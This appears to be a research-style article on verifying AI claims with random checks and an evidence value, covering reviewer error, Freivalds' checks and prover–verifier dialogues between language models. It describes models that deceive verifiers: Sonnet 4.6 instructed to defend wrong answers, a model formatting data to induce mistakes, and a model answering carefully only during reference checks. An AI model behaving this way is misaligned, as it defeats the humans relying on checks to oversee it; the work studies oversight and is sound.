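1. Before the dialogue, the organizer lists every requirement. Each session must fit the times when its speakers and room are available, and sessions that share a speaker or a room must not overlap.
2. In each round, the organizer draws one requirement at random and asks the model for the relevant records and a comparison of the times.
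3. The organizer compares the reply with the original records. If they don't match, or the schedule breaks the requirement, the organizer rejects the claim.
4. After a pass, the organizer accepts if the evidence is strong enough and otherwise asks again. If the round budget runs out first, the organizer rejects.

Suppose the schedule has Lee giving a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sitting on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. If the organizer randomly picks the requirement that these sessions don't overlap, the check fails regardless of the model's answer. As in consultancy, a single model answers a weaker judge's questions, but here the judge follows a fixed rule for accepting.

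The claim stays fixed throughout a review, so if the model corrects its schedule, the organizer has to start a new review. The guarantee covers only one review at a time, so the organizer also has to limit resubmissions.

### Turning passed checks into evidence

A passed check counts as evidence only if there is a known limit on how often a false claim would pass it. If a schedule breaks one of 20 requirements, checking one at random misses the broken one with probability 19/20, so the false-pass bound is 0.95.

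The organizer keeps a running value that starts at 1, divides it by the false-pass bound after each pass, and sets it to 0 after a failure. The organizer accepts the claim when the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest tolerable probability of accepting a false claim. For δ = 5%, the threshold is 20.

To see why this works, suppose the claim is false and the value before a check is M. With probability at most 0.95 it rises to M/0.95, and otherwise it falls to 0. The average after the check is therefore at most

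0.95 × M/0.95 + 0.05 × 0 = M.

The value behaves like the money of a gambler whose bets are fair at best, so its average can't rise above the initial 1, no matter when the organizer stops. If the organizer accepted false claims in more than 5% of reviews, with a value of at least 20 each time, the average would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible.

This is Ville's inequality. Jean Ville introduced these processes into probability theory in his 1939 thesis and stressed that they can be interpreted as bets, according to *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009). *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that he called the result the theorem of gamblers' ruin: a gambler who starts with one unit has little chance of winning the casino's entire capital.

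The checks don't have to be independent or equally strong. The organizer only has to fix each bound before the check, and the bound has to hold given everything that has happened so far. For example, 30 passes with a bound of 0.95 each bring the value to 4.7. If the organizer then finds software that checks a random half of the list in each pass, it misses a single broken requirement with probability 1/2, so each further pass doubles the value. Three such passes take it to 37, well over the threshold.

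*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) shows that a system loses its error guarantee if it runs an ordinary significance test after every step and stops at the first good result. The paper compares this to p-hacking. With ten independent tests, each with a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false success is about 40%.

The threshold also certifies only the claim for which the bounds were derived. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses a similar rule to decide when to stop sampling responses from a model. There, reaching the threshold shows that one answer dominates the model's responses, but a model can give the same wrong answer consistently.

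### A schedule with 20 requirements

Suppose the conference has 12 sessions, and eight pairs of sessions share a speaker or a room, which makes 20 requirements. An organizer who never makes a mistake needs 59 passes, because the value is 19.6 after 58 and 20.6 after 59. Since 20.6 is slightly above the threshold, the actual chance of accepting a schedule with one conflict is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%.

Making 59 checks on a list of 20 requirements is wasteful because the organizer keeps drawing the same ones. An organizer who crosses off each requirement after checking it needs only 19 passing checks, which leave one requirement that has a 1/20 chance of being the broken one. The evidence rule also allows this, because the false-pass bound falls as the list gets shorter. But crossing off requirements relies on the earlier checks being correct. If the organizer misjudges a broken requirement and crosses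 it off, they can't draw it again.

Choosing checks at random saves work only if every false claim fails a substantial share of the possible checks, as in the robust computations of *How to Avoid Debate*.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Now suppose the organizer carries out each check correctly with probability at least 95%. A false schedule fails a check if the draw hits the broken requirement and the organizer judges it correctly, which has probability 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The false-pass bound rises from 0.95 to 0.9525. In general, if a correct check passes a false claim with probability at most q, and the reviewer checks correctly with probability at least c, the bound is

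1 − c(1 − q).

Even in the worst case, where every incorrect check lets the false claim pass, the number of passes needed rises only from 59 to 62.

Mistakes do far more harm when the claim is true. One failed check is enough for rejection, so a mistake in any of the 62 checks could lead the organizer to reject a schedule without conflicts. The organizer's guaranteed chance of completing all 62 without a mistake is only 0.95⁶², or about 4%. The table shows how quickly this guarantee falls as the number of checks grows, for the same list and δ = 5%, if the model always supplies the right records.

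| Reliability of each check | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 100% |
| 99.9% | 59 | 94% |
| 99% | 60 | 55% |
| 95% | 62 | 4% |
| 90% | 66 | 0.1% |

To accept a true claim with probability at least 80%, the organizer could make only about one mistake in 265 checks. The model's mistakes also lower the chance of acceptance. If it supplies adequate records 98% of the time, the 4% in the table falls to about 1%. These mistakes don't affect soundness, because soundness assumes nothing about the model's honesty or competence.

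The last column is a minimum. An organizer whose only mistake is to overlook conflicts would accept every true schedule. But at 95% reliability, the guarantees allow a true schedule to pass 4.2% of the time and a false one 4.9% of the time, so they don't even ensure that a true schedule is more likely to pass than a false one.

Going through the list once would be better here, because it takes 20 checks instead of 62. If each check is 95% reliable, the organizer would miss a single conflict at most 5% of the time and accept a true schedule at least 36% of the time.

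A second look before each rejection would help even more. If the organizer rejects only after finding a problem both times, and the second look is 95% reliable whatever happened in the first, a true schedule fails a check with probability at most 0.25%. The organizer then needs 65 passes with random draws, and accepts a true schedule with probability at least 85%. This gain disappears if the cause of the first mistake, such as a confusing record, also causes the second.

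### Where the reliability figure comes from

An organizer who overestimates their own reliability does limited damage to soundness. If they assume perfect checking and stop after 59 passes but are actually 95% reliable, the chance of accepting a false schedule rises to at most 5.7%. At 50% reliability, it could reach 22%.

The figure is hard to establish, however, because it must hold after every possible dialogue and for every reply the model might send. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc point out that a model could send accurate information in a form that makes mistakes more likely. It might give the time of Lee's keynote in local time and that of the panel in Greenwich time. A success rate averaged over many people and tasks would not rule this out.

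Well-meant help can have a similar effect. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes a study in which people checked AI-generated answers against documents. They were faster with either retrieved passages or explanations written by a language model than with only the full document. But with the explanations, they also relied more on the answers and were worse at spotting wrong ones.

### The shortest and longest useful review

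Each additional check makes the reviewer less likely to accept a false claim, but also less likely to accept a true one. The limit on false acceptance therefore sets a minimum number of checks, and the limit on false rejection sets a maximum. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no number of checks meets both limits.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc give an example with stronger checks, each of which a false claim passes at most 20% of the time. The reviewer's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points each round. Any fixed number of checks from 2 to 11 meets the targets of accepting at most 10% of false claims and at least 80% of true ones. No fixed number of checks meets the same targets for the 20-requirement schedule with 95% reliability.

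A reviewer with a fixed amount of effort also has less for each check in a longer review. In an illustrative model, as the total effort rises from 20 to 180 units, the longest acceptable review grows from four checks to ten, while the shortest acceptable review stays at two.

### Five small checks or one full check

Splitting a review into small checks can still be better than one complete check if the complete check is hard enough. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc illustrate this with a product of two 20 × 20 matrices modulo 101. The reviewer wants to accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a correct one at least 90% of the time.

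The reviewer can either multiply the matrices in full and compare the result with the claimed product, or run Freivalds' check five times with fresh random vectors. Both options use the same calculating tool and the same total effort.

| | One full multiplication | Five Freivalds checks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a correctly executed check passes a wrong product | 0 | 1/2 for each check |
| Assumed reliability of each check | 93.8% | about 99.1% |
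| Wrong product accepted, at most | 6.2% | 3.3% |
| Correct product accepted, at least | 93.8% | 91.1% |
| Meets both targets | no | yes |

The full multiplication would always expose a wrong product if the reviewer made no mistakes, but a single mistake can hide the error. With five separate checks, a wrong product has to survive all of them. The example leaves little room, however. With the same total effort, four checks would accept up to 6.5% of wrong products, and six, with less effort for each, would guarantee acceptance of only 86.6% of correct ones. (The calculation also assumes that the model's replies are adequate 99% of the time.)

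Doing the full multiplication twice would push false acceptance below 0.4%, but the guaranteed acceptance rate for correct products would fall to 88%. It would also exceed the example's limit on arithmetic.

The comparison depends on the assumed difficulty of each task, which nobody has measured. If the full multiplication is half as demanding as assumed, its reliability rises to 96.6% and it meets both targets too. Justifying a split review therefore requires evidence of how often people make mistakes on the particular tasks.

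Five checks are enough here because each pass doubles the evidence, while a pass on the 20-item list adds only about 5%. A reviewer who cannot reach the threshold within the budget would do better to find stronger checks, or tools that prevent mistakes, than to ask for more rounds.

### Following up a suspicion

Random draws do not depend on what the organizer notices during the dialogue. If the organizer instead questioned whichever speaker's entries looked odd, a model that knew this could keep attention on harmless entries, so the chance that such a question would expose a false claim is unknown.

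Zhang, Foster and Sedoc let the organizer mix the two kinds of question. Before each round, the organizer fixes a probability λ of making a random reference check, and otherwise follows the dialogue. If the reference check exposes a false claim with probability at least ρ, the mixture exposes it with probability at least λρ, even if the follow-up questions never catch anything. With mistakes in checking, the false-pass bound becomes

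1 − c · λ · ρ.

With 20 requirements, perfect checking and a reference check in half the rounds, the bound is 0.975, and the organizer needs 119 passes instead of 59. Each pass adds the same small amount of evidence, whichever kind of question was asked. Follow-ups therefore don't reduce the number of passes needed to accept a claim, but a good one can end the review of a false claim much sooner.

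The organizer must choose λ before drawing the question. If the organizer could skip a reference check after seeing which requirement came up, the model's earlier replies might influence which checks were skipped. The proof also assumes that the model sees only the question, not whether it came from the random draw. Otherwise, the model could answer carefully only during reference checks.

Mixing reference checks with other checks doesn't make up for a weak reference check. For a schedule with ten sessions, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc list 100 requirements, because they check every pair of sessions for both speaker and room conflicts. With 90% reliability and a reference check in one round out of five, the organizer would need 1,663 passes. A reference check in every round would reduce this to 332, but that is still far above the budget of 20 rounds, so the review would reject every schedule,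 whether the claim is true or false.

Some questions, such as why the keynote comes before lunch, only ask for an explanation. The answer may help the organizer choose the next check, but a false schedule can come with an equally good explanation. A clarifying question therefore has a false-pass bound of 1, and dividing by 1 leaves the value unchanged. The question still uses up a round, so an organizer who has 60 rounds and needs 59 passes can ask only one such question.

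### Dialogues between two language models

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also studied dialogues in which language models played both roles, a method they call prover–verifier deliberation. The prover chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and breaks its reasoning into small claims. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the claim it finds weakest. The prover may revise its answer, so the researchers treat an answer as certified only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

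No human took part in these experiments, and the model verifiers did not run prescribed checks or keep an evidence value. They could accept an answer without asking anything. The results therefore show whether an answer the verifier accepts after such a conversation is more likely to be right, but they don't test the 5% guarantee or measure how reliably people check.

The first test used the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond. Each row of the table pairs a prover with a smaller verifier from the same company.

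| Prover and verifier | Accuracy of answers accepted unchanged | Accuracy of the rest | Wrong first answers accepted unchanged | Right first answers accepted unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% | 51.1% | 7 of 47 | 101 of 151 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% | 2 of 45 | 83 of 153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 |

Acceptance by the verifier multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 4.5 for the Claude pair and about 12 for the GPT pair. Acceptance by the Gemini verifier was much less informative. Nearly all the answers were right whether or not it accepted them, and the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. The three verifiers failed to accept between 33% and 46% of the first answers that were right.

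A dialogue needs at least two model calls, and the single-attempt versions averaged three to six per question. A method that is simpler to implement is to sample the same model eight times and trust an answer if all eight agree. In a separate run with Sonnet 4.6, this covered 72% of the questions with 91.5% accuracy. Dialogue with Haiku covered 77% with 84.2% accuracy, but used about three calls instead of eight. When the verifier had to ask at least one question, accuracy rose to 89.9%, coverage fell to 65%, and the number of calls doubled.

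Comparing samples and questioning the answer catch partly different errors. On the 107 questions where eight samples agreed and the verifier also accepted the answer unchanged, 96.3% of the answers were right. Using both methods takes more calls and leaves nearly half the questions without a trusted answer.

### Deliberate lies and harder questions

In another experiment, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers to the same 198 questions and told it to defend a wrong answer to each. The verifier, Haiku 4.5, was not told about this and accepted the wrong answer in 12 runs (6.1%). When the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 runs (9.1%). The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.307).

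Haiku accepted 14.9% of Sonnet's honest mistakes, more than either rate for deliberate lies. The number of honest mistakes is small, but the difference is plausible because honest mistakes tend to occur on difficult questions, where a small verifier also struggles, whereas the lies covered every question, including the easy ones. None of these rates is an upper bound on how often a prover trained against this verifier could get wrong answers accepted.

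On 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku's acceptance no longer signalled a right answer. Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and 25.0% of its right ones. The answers it accepted were right 15.2% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the rest, although this difference too may be due to chance. One possible explanation is that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't assess at all.

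A stronger pair of models, with GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, did better on the same questions. The verifier accepted 73.5% of right first answers unchanged and 36.9% of wrong ones, so acceptance doubled the odds that an answer was right. A review that met the targets of the matrix example would multiply those odds by at least 18.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc propose a study with three groups of human reviewers, all given the same claims, tools and total time. One group would make a single full check, another would make small checks using a fixed set of evidence, and the third would make the same small checks but ask a model for the evidence. Comparing the first two groups would show whether splitting the work helps, and comparing the last two would show whether dialogue with the model adds anything.
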